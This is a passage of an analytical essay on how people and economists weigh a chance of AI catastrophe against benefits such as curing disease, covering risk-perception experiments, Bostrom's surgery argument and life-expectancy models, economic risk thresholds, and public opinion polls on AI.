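People would be responsible for building an AI that killed someone, whereas a death from disease can be nobody's fault. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how such differences affect judgement. Participants thought the same outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill, was worse if people had caused it than if nature had. They also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this second result to the affect heuristic, meaning that people's existing feelings about a technology influenced how they interpreted new information about it. A simple preference for nature can't explain the result, since people build both reactors and solar panels.

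*Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011) compared natural and artificial hazards using pairs of scenarios with the same outcome and severity, and found that people preferred the natural ones. It cites an earlier survey in which 45% of people said natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. That belief could explain why people prefer natural products, but not why they prefer one of two equally severe injuries.

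Siegrist and Sütterlin regard it as biased to judge the same bird deaths as worse when a company spilled the oil than when it seeped out naturally. But people who learn that a company caused the spill also learn that someone may have been careless and that the company could do it again. They may be rating how bad the whole event was, when the researcher meant to ask only how bad the deaths were. An experiment could ask both questions. If people rated the deaths themselves as worse when a company had caused them, their answers would be much harder to defend.

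This kind of preference could make a large difference to the 19-to-1 gamble. On the earlier scale, where everyone's death counts as a loss of 100, someone who judges the gamble by expected value and thinks deaths caused by AI are twice as bad as deaths from disease would need a benefit of 10.5 instead of 5.3. The doubling is only an illustration, since these experiments don't provide a figure that could be used for AI.

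### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

The best-known experiments on omission bias are about vaccination. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who wants a child to have the best chance of surviving should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many participants set their limit well below that, and some would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

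Other researchers have disputed how common the bias is. Connolly and Reb (2003) found little sign of it in their vaccination experiments and argued that the earlier questions had been poor tests. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments that again found the bias, but also found some people with the opposite preference for acting. In the much larger survey by Toubia and colleagues, more than half of respondents accepted the potentially deadly vaccine, so omission bias can hardly be universal.

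It is debatable whether weighing deaths caused by a technology more heavily than deaths from natural causes is a mistake. In *Risk within reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argued that society often gives too much weight to "risks of commission rather than omission", and to the risks of new technologies whose size is hard to estimate. They also thought people underestimate how many deaths heart disease and stroke cause. If they are right, people will tend to undervalue AI's potential medical benefits and overreact to its potential harms. But law and ordinary morality treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them, and a person who refuses to risk an AI catastrophe for that reason isn't misjudging any probabilities.

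Omission bias and the preference for natural harm would be hard to tell apart in a poll about the 19-to-1 gamble, because taking the gamble means acting and risking deaths caused by humans, while refusing means leaving things as they are and letting people die of disease. To separate the two, researchers could tell half of the participants that the AI will start automatically unless they stop it. Refusing would then require action, but the causes of death would stay the same. If more people let the gamble go ahead in that version, omission bias would be a likely reason.

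### When a comparison backfires

Companies have often tried to reassure people by comparing an industrial risk with an everyday one. In 1988 Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that advised caution with this tactic. It ranked types of comparison by how well the public was likely to receive them. Comparing a plant's emissions with the previous year's or with a legal standard ranked high, while comparing them with an unrelated risk, such as smoking or driving, ranked at the bottom.

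A neighbour of the plant might understandably object, because she chose to drive and gets something out of it, but she didn't choose the emissions. If the manager tells her that her car is more dangerous, she may conclude that he is avoiding her question, and trust him less than if he had made no comparison.

When Roth and colleagues tested the manual's ranking in 1990, people's answers didn't follow the predicted order. The researchers gave several groups the manual's own examples, in a story about a plant manager speaking to a local community, and asked how acceptable each comparison was. People who read about a plant may be less easily offended than people who live beside one, so the test doesn't prove that unrelated comparisons are harmless. But it means the ranking was a set of educated guesses, and we can't assume it would hold for AI.

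A statement such as "a 5% risk from AI is no worse than seven years of ordinary life" has most of the features the manual warned about. It compares an imposed risk with a familiar one that nobody can fully avoid, and it could easily sound dismissive. In one respect, though, disease is a fairer comparison for AI than driving is for a chemical plant. Closing the plant wouldn't change how dangerous driving is, whereas refusing the 19-to-1 gamble would mean giving up a likely cure for most disease, so the deaths from disease are part of the choice. People might reasonably object to hearing about those deaths as a reason not to worry, yet still want to know about them before deciding whether to accept the risk.

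### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Comparisons with baseline mortality count deaths, but extinction would also prevent anyone from living afterwards. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, examined how much this matters to people. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

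Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because humanity could recover from the first catastrophe. Only 23% of the British participants who answered this question agreed with him. The researchers gave other randomly chosen groups different versions:

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
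| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who thought the second difference was greater, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

The reminder asked people to consider that humanity could recover and "go on to a long future" if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. It more than doubled the share of British participants who thought the second difference was greater. That comparison includes only people who gave the expected ranking, and somewhat fewer did so after reading the reminder, so the two groups weren't selected in quite the same way. Counting everyone assigned to each version avoids that problem, and the share still doubles, from 19% to 39%.

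Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The sterility version supports this, since it ends humanity without killing anyone. But its American result, 29%, wasn't reliably different from 19%. The reminder also mentioned only considerations that make extinction seem worse, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

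The low figures don't show that most people think extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Suppose someone thinks that losing humanity's future is as bad as a further 4 billion deaths. They would count the second difference as 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 billion deaths, which is still less than 6.4 billion. They would therefore choose the first difference and appear to agree with people who care only about the number of deaths. Only people who consider the loss of the future worse than 4.8 billion deaths would choose the second difference, so the experiment can't distinguish people who give the future moderate weight from those who give it none.

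Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect, but it also gave people new information by promising a world without war, crime or depression if humanity survived. That makes extinction a greater loss for anyone who cares about future people. A promise that AI will cure most disease could work similarly if people believe humanity will eventually get those cures anyway. The catastrophe would then destroy a better future, so people might become less willing to take the gamble. If they think only this gamble can bring the cures, the promise should make it more attractive.

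*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The two samples answered about twenty months apart, so the wording of the questions may not account for all of the difference. Even so, the difference resembles the reversals between separate and joint evaluation, because most people called extinction the top priority when asked about it alone, but people ranked it lower when they saw it alongside other issues.

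The first group's median estimate of the chance of extinction within a hundred years was 5%, the same as in the 19-to-1 gamble. Their median threshold for making prevention the top priority was a 30% chance, and in a Chinese sample it was 40%. Someone with a 30% threshold might still refuse to accept a 5% risk in exchange for a cure, because deciding what governments should work on first is different from accepting a new danger.

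Coleman and colleagues also tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same question about all of humanity. This group's median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who weren't asked about the city first. But both groups gave extinction about the same priority when they weighed it against healthcare and four other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

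## Weighing AI catastrophe against ordinary deaths: Bostrom's surgery argument

Nick Bostrom thinks refusing the 19-to-1 gamble is less safe than it looks, because almost everyone alive today will die within several decades anyway unless medicine changes radically. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs a catastrophe against these ordinary deaths and argues that people now alive could gain from accepting even a high risk. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people in almost every field. The benefit he expects from it is larger than the one in the gamble, because it includes treatments for ageing as well as disease.

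### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom is replying to writers such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote a 2023 article arguing that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. That game is played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, and the 19-to-1 gamble would be like playing with twenty chambers. But good odds are a poor reason to play, because anyone who refuses is unharmed.

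Bostrom's alternative analogy is that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. She could die during the operation. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that keeps growing. If the surgery succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Refusing is also risky, so she has to compare the two risks.

The two analogies suggest different reference points. The roulette player loses nothing by refusing, but the patient loses her chance of recovery. In the earlier prospect-theory calculation, this kind of shift reduces the benefit people need to accept the risk from 27 to 9, on a scale where everyone's death is a loss of 100. If a catastrophe would take 40 years of life from the average person, the benefit needed falls from about 11 extra years to fewer than 4.

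More people should therefore accept the gamble after hearing the surgery analogy than after hearing the roulette one. This is a prediction based on other kinds of choices, not a measured effect on opinion about AI. The prediction also depends on whether people see ageing as an illness. A healthy thirty-year-old may see death at eighty-five as the normal end of a life, and so not feel like a patient who needs an operation. If the analogy changes her mind, it works as an emphasis frame, by drawing her attention to deaths she had not counted.

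The surgery analogy also makes the risk seem better understood than it is. A heart surgeon can estimate a patient's risk from how many earlier patients died during the operation, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has ever launched one.

### How much risk for how many years

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, so life expectancy would be around 1,400 years.

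Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If people could expect only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 19-to-1 gamble is far below both limits. With a 95% chance of success, the new life expectancy has to be more than 40/0.95 = 42.1 years to justify the gamble, so just over two extra years are enough. Bostrom also gives more weight to better years. A success that added no years would still justify the gamble if it made life 5.3% better.

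The 97% limit looks less odd, though still extreme, when applied to the heart patient. Going from 40 years to 1,400 multiplies life expectancy by 35. For someone with six months to live, the same ratio would mean having 17.5 years to live. Some patients would accept a very dangerous operation for that, though perhaps not one that kills 97 people in 100.

The rule treats every year as equally valuable, however many a person already has. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. He therefore also tries a formula from health economics in which each extra year counts for less than the one before. If the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, the 97% limit falls to 93% and the 33% limit to 26%. The earlier gamble then needs 2.9 extra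 years instead of 2.1. These changes are small, so anyone who finds the 97% limit absurd must object to something other than the equal weighting of years.

Under the model's assumptions, a launch would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

### Counting deaths instead of years

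About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the gamble's expected death toll is 410 million. Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, so this toll equals about 6.6 years of ordinary deaths. If superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths, and refusing the gamble delayed it by more than 6.6 years, refusing would lead to more deaths on average than accepting.

A cure for most disease wouldn't prevent all deaths. If it prevented two-thirds, the delay would have to be nearly ten years.

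A count of deaths also leaves out how many years of life each person loses. Most people who die of disease are old, whereas a catastrophe would kill children too. If a cure gave each person it saved ten more years, and a catastrophe took 40 years from the average victim, the expected loss from the gamble would be 16.4 billion years of life, compared with 620 million from a year of ordinary deaths. The gamble's expected loss would then equal about 26 years of ordinary deaths. This adjustment matters much less if superintelligence can also reverse ageing, because an 80-year-old would then have about as much to gain as a child.

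### Waiting for a better surgeon

A heart patient can often postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Both the roulette analogy and the 97% rule leave out the option of waiting. Someone who refuses the 19-to-1 gamble today might accept it in five years if researchers have reduced the risk to 1%.

Bostrom's second model asks how long to wait. The longer people wait, the safer the launch, but some of them will die before it happens. The model gives everyone a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40) and about 0.07% after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk of catastrophe falls by a fraction *g* each year, his formula implies that people should wait until it reaches

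(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

For a yearly fall of 10%, *r* is 0.105 and the result is about 19%. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
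| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is slow, and it need not last long if progress is fast. The 19-to-1 gamble carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If that risk fell by 10% a year, a year's delay would lower it by half a percentage point, to 4.5%, but 2.5% of people in the model would die in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 37% a year.

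But the model overstates the harm of short delays. A death rate of 2.5% means about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age. For the next few years, the current rate of about 0.76% is more relevant. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile if a 5% risk falls by more than about 12% a year. If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is a little over two years instead of seven months.

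Bostrom also considers people who care less about benefits the further off they are. Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the 19% in the table to 15%, so people should wait longer. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the figure would rise to 25%, because waiting would mean missing out on more.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore recommends developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If researchers can run informative safety tests during the pause, the best policy is to launch early when the results are good and wait longer when they are bad.

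The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long, so in the models their best date is earlier than it is for people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on these models alone. Governments might implement a pause badly, for example by driving research into secret military programmes, or they might never lift it. These dangers count against some ways of waiting, but they don't mean that the only options are to build advanced AI now or never build it.

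### What life expectancy leaves out

A central complaint in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is that the calculation may have little to do with what people want. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, predicts that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's coin flip also suggests that people care about more than the expected number of years.

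Many people care about their children at least as much as themselves. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one so that she lives to see the cures. This is a reasonable answer about timing, but it doesn't address the wish for someone in the family, or in humanity, to survive.

That wish depends on whether people face a risk together or separately. Take a family of four in which each person has a 5% chance of dying:

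| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one dies | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four die | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |

A mother who most fears outliving a child might prefer the shared risk, while someone who cares most about the family continuing should strongly prefer separate risks. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, so Bostrom's rule rates them equally. He notes that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the rule would favour killing 96% of humanity for certain if the other 4% then lived for 1,400 years. When a reader raised this kind of example, Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

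The argument's largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom openly leaves for later work. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it makes extinction less likely. Häggström finds the new focus on existing people irresponsible because policymakers could use the conclusions while ignoring the limits Bostrom places on them.

How much difference future generations make depends on the size of the benefit. Let *F* be the value of humanity's future after everyone now alive has died, measured in years of life per living person, and suppose that only a catastrophe would change it. If success raises life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the 19-to-1 gamble is worth taking only if

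0.95 × (60 + *F*) > 40 + *F*,

which means that *F* has to be below 340 years. That is the equivalent of about 38 billion future lives of 73 years each. If success brings 1,400 years, the limit is 25,800 years per person, or nearly 3 trillion lives. Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years could refuse even then, while someone who gives unborn people little weight could accept in both cases.

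Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The surgery analogy is weakest here because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and the patients in this case are eight billion people, many of them healthy. A vote to wait would also impose the delay on people who hadn't agreed to it, including those who would die before the cures arrived. How much that matters depends on whether failing to save people is as bad as killing them.

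The benefit is uncertain too. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, might still fail to cure ageing, or the treatments might reach only the rich. This hardly matters under Bostrom's simple rule, because a 1,400-year lifespan is so long. Even if a launch that avoided catastrophe had only a 1 in 600 chance of giving everyone that lifespan, and otherwise changed nothing, the rule would still favour launching at a 5% risk of death. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the rule.

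Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would make refusing more attractive. If a launch with a 95% chance of survival promised 60 years of life, and ordinary research would provide 58 anyway, the gamble would lower life expectancy, since 0.95 × 60 is 57. Bostrom accepts the general point. In his example, if ageing-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates. He doubts that less advanced AI will bring such gains quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and time to spread. Some of the same obstacles would probably slow a superintelligence's cures, but he assumes in his models that death rates fall on the day of the launch.

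### What economists would accept

Bostrom measures the benefit mainly in years of life. Economists have also asked how much risk would be worth taking for wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if

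1% × the value of a year of life < 10%,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The cost is therefore 6%, and the AI should run. As people get richer, they will give up a larger multiple of their consumption for another year of life, so the AI should stop once the ratio reaches 10.

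How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the *curvature* of utility. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones finds that with a curvature of 1, the AI should run for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it should run for only four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it shouldn't run at all at either curvature.

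His second model is closer to the 19-to-1 gamble because the whole risk comes at the start. At a curvature of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, so he would narrowly refuse a 5% risk. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. On Jones's numbers, life today already has six-sevenths of the highest value it could reach, so infinite wealth could justify a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver much of the remaining gain without AI, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

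Longer lives raise the limit far more than wealth does. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on wellbeing doesn't restrict the gain from longer lives because, as Jones puts it, that gain is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. This also explains why Bostrom's limits are so high.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner are much more cautious about wealth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity if AI raised growth to 30% a year and the planner discounted the future by 3% a year. The table compares their limits with the others.

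| Model | Benefit if all goes well | Highest one-off risk worth taking | Takes a 5% risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | Yes |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | Yes |
| Jones, curvature just above 1 | 10% growth | 35% | Yes |
| Jones, curvature 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% | No |
| Jones, curvature 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | Yes |
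| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1 | 30% growth | 45% | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% | No |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 2 | 30% growth | 0.001% | No |

Curvature can't be the whole explanation, because at a curvature of 2, Jones's limit for wealth alone is more than 4,000 times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, even though he assumes that AI brings slower growth. The main cause is the value of a year of life in each model. Growiec and Prettner assume that at some minimum level of consumption, life is worth no more than death. Their results are consistent with a minimum of about 1/47,000 of today's level, or $1 a year for someone who now spends $47,000.

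At a curvature of 1.5, which they think realistic, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. People in their model are already so close to the ceiling that more wealth can hardly help them, while a catastrophe would take away nearly everything they could ever have. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in their formula too, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and the planner takes the 5% risk.

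Their case for spending more on safety is more robust. At a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the share is still about 80%. The planner would give up at least 10% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They report that above a curvature of 1, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction.

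Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less ruinous than it sounds, because with growth of 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how to spend it to achieve that.

None of these models gives extra weight to the risk of everyone dying at once. Jones admits that he treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would see extinction as worse. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for seeing it as worse, which is that a family or a species can recover from scattered deaths by having more children, but not from everyone dying at once. Counting this difference would lower the risk limits in both papers.

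The people who make decisions about AI may not share the public's attitude to risk. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's concern that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may also feel that competition forces them to take the risk.

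## What polls on AI find when the question includes benefits

Bostrom and the economists calculate how much risk would be worth taking for a given benefit. Few pollsters have asked the public that question. Many ask only about the danger, others ask people to weigh harm against good and give a single answer, and some ask people to choose between safety and something they might have to give up, such as faster progress.

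Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes all of these forms. Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers across the United States, and it released these results on 30 September:

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
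| Harm against good | Will AI do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Safety against speed | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Pace | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

In all, 73% were concerned about human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life and 34% expected more good than harm. The two questions concern different harms, so the 20-point gap between 73% and 53% doesn't show that mentioning benefits made people less worried. A translator might fear extinction and still expect AI to make her working week easier. Since 73% and 34% add up to 107%, at least 7% of the sample must have been concerned about survival while expecting more good than harm in daily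 life. The 73% also includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", whereas the 53% includes only those who thought the harm would outweigh the good.

In Australia, the gap is reversed. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults. Although the question mentioned both problems and solutions, 65% chose the negative answer. Only 25% thought AI posed a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. Roy Morgan asked what people believed about the risk within a fixed period, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were, without specifying a period. Those differences could easily matter more than whether a question mentions benefits.

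Quinnipiac's 73% is also not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because "could potentially" covers a chance of one in ten thousand as well as one in two. A poll that Public First conducted online for Politico on 13–15 September came closer to one. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. But some respondents may use "moderate" to mean a 1% chance and others a 30% chance.

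People can also reject a statement about AI risk without thinking the risk is low. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the statement to explain why. The most common reason was that other problems, especially climate change, were more important, and the second was that AI would not cause extinction. Only the people who gave the second reason clearly thought the risk was low. Those who gave the first were comparing AI with other problems, as Coleman and colleagues' participants did when they ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues.

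### What people do with a middle answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser of Our World in Data compares recent polls by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center. He included only polls that selected people at random, which excluded online panels that anyone can join. To show how misleading such panels can be, he cites one in which a fifth of young Americans called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

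All five polls found more negative than positive views of AI, but the margin varied widely. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In March, Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 people whether AI would do more harm or more good.

| Poll | Negative | In between | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
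|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 1.6 |

The negative share is almost the same in both polls, but the positive share is 25 percentage points higher in Quinnipiac's. This may mean that most people in Pew's middle group lean towards AI when they have to pick a side. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Pew asked about feeling excited and Quinnipiac asked about expecting good results. Still, Pew's ratio of more than five concerned Americans to every excited one depends heavily on the poll offering a middle answer.

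A single scale also hides people who feel strongly both ways. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about concern and excitement separately. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. At least 15% were therefore both concerned and excited.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, also kept risk and benefit apart. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 and asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for three different groups. These are the shares who chose one of the top two of five answers:

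| AI will be... | Mostly or very risky | Mostly or very beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| for society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| for the average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| for you personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

Almost twice as many people saw a high risk for society as saw a high benefit, but about equal numbers saw a high risk and a high benefit for themselves. A pollster who asks about "you" could therefore report a divided public, while one who asks about society could report a worried one, even if both mention benefits in the same way. Since 85.6% of people thought AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it at least somewhat beneficial, at least 60% must have thought both.

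Many people already expect benefits from AI before a pollster mentions any. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an online survey from October 2025 in which 60% said AI was somewhat or very likely to help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. Telling these people that AI might cure most disease would add little to what they already believe. It should affect the other 40% more, unless they don't believe it.

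### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Quinnipiac's 86% may not show that people would give up progress for safety, because slower development is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to develop quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Most supporters of safety standards may therefore have seen the delay as a second advantage. They would have had something to lose if the question had said "even if it delays a cure for cancer".

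The same poll asked how important various goals were for the government. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. People could rate every goal as very important, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Questions about pausing AI development come closer to a trade-off between risks and benefits, and the answers depend heavily on the other options offered. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked about an immediate pause until AI was proven safe.

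| Poll | Choice | For pausing or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Support or oppose the leaders' pause | 69% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for a pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | One of four options, including slowing down | 30% |

Support for a pause seems to have fallen more because later questions offered more attractive alternatives than because Americans became more relaxed about AI. In Pew's polls, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Politico's question mentioned benefits, and support for a pause was lower than in the first two polls. But support was lower still in Quinnipiac's poll, where 47% of the sample chose an option to slow down. Some of these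 people would probably have supported a pause if the only alternative had been to oppose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

In an Australian campaign survey, a balanced approach to regulation was the most popular choice, but 69% chose strict rules when they could choose only between minimal and strict ones (Minderoo, 2026). Someone could truthfully cite this survey to say either that Australians want balance or that they want strict rules.

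Politico's poll also shows that the level of risk people see doesn't settle whether they will accept it. While 63% saw at least a moderate risk, only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. The difference was similar among 2024 voters for Kamala Harris (70% and 58%) and Donald Trump (60% and 44%). The wording may have raised support for a pause. It described today's AI as "good enough", which encourages people to use what they already have as their reference point and see a pause as keeping it. Support might have been lower if the question had described a pause as giving up cures.

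Eom and colleagues asked for opinions on several moral statements, two of which mention benefits:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence" | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence" | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
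| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

Of the two statements in favour of AI, the one that mentions benefits gets nine percentage points more agreement, which fits the idea that mentioning benefits wins support. The two statements against AI get almost the same level of agreement. About a quarter of Americans say that creating AI is wrong whatever it brings, and a larger promised benefit presumably wouldn't change their minds. But the statements in each pair also differ in other ways. "Irresponsible" is milder than "moral obligation", and that difference alone could account for the nine points.

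The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave AI's benefits more than a passing mention. Its respondents read that AI had brought many positive results, and then read about concerns such as attacks on energy grids. This is a good way to find out what people think after hearing both sides, but it can't show how reading about the benefits affected their answers, because no group read only about the dangers.

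### A 1% chance for twenty more years

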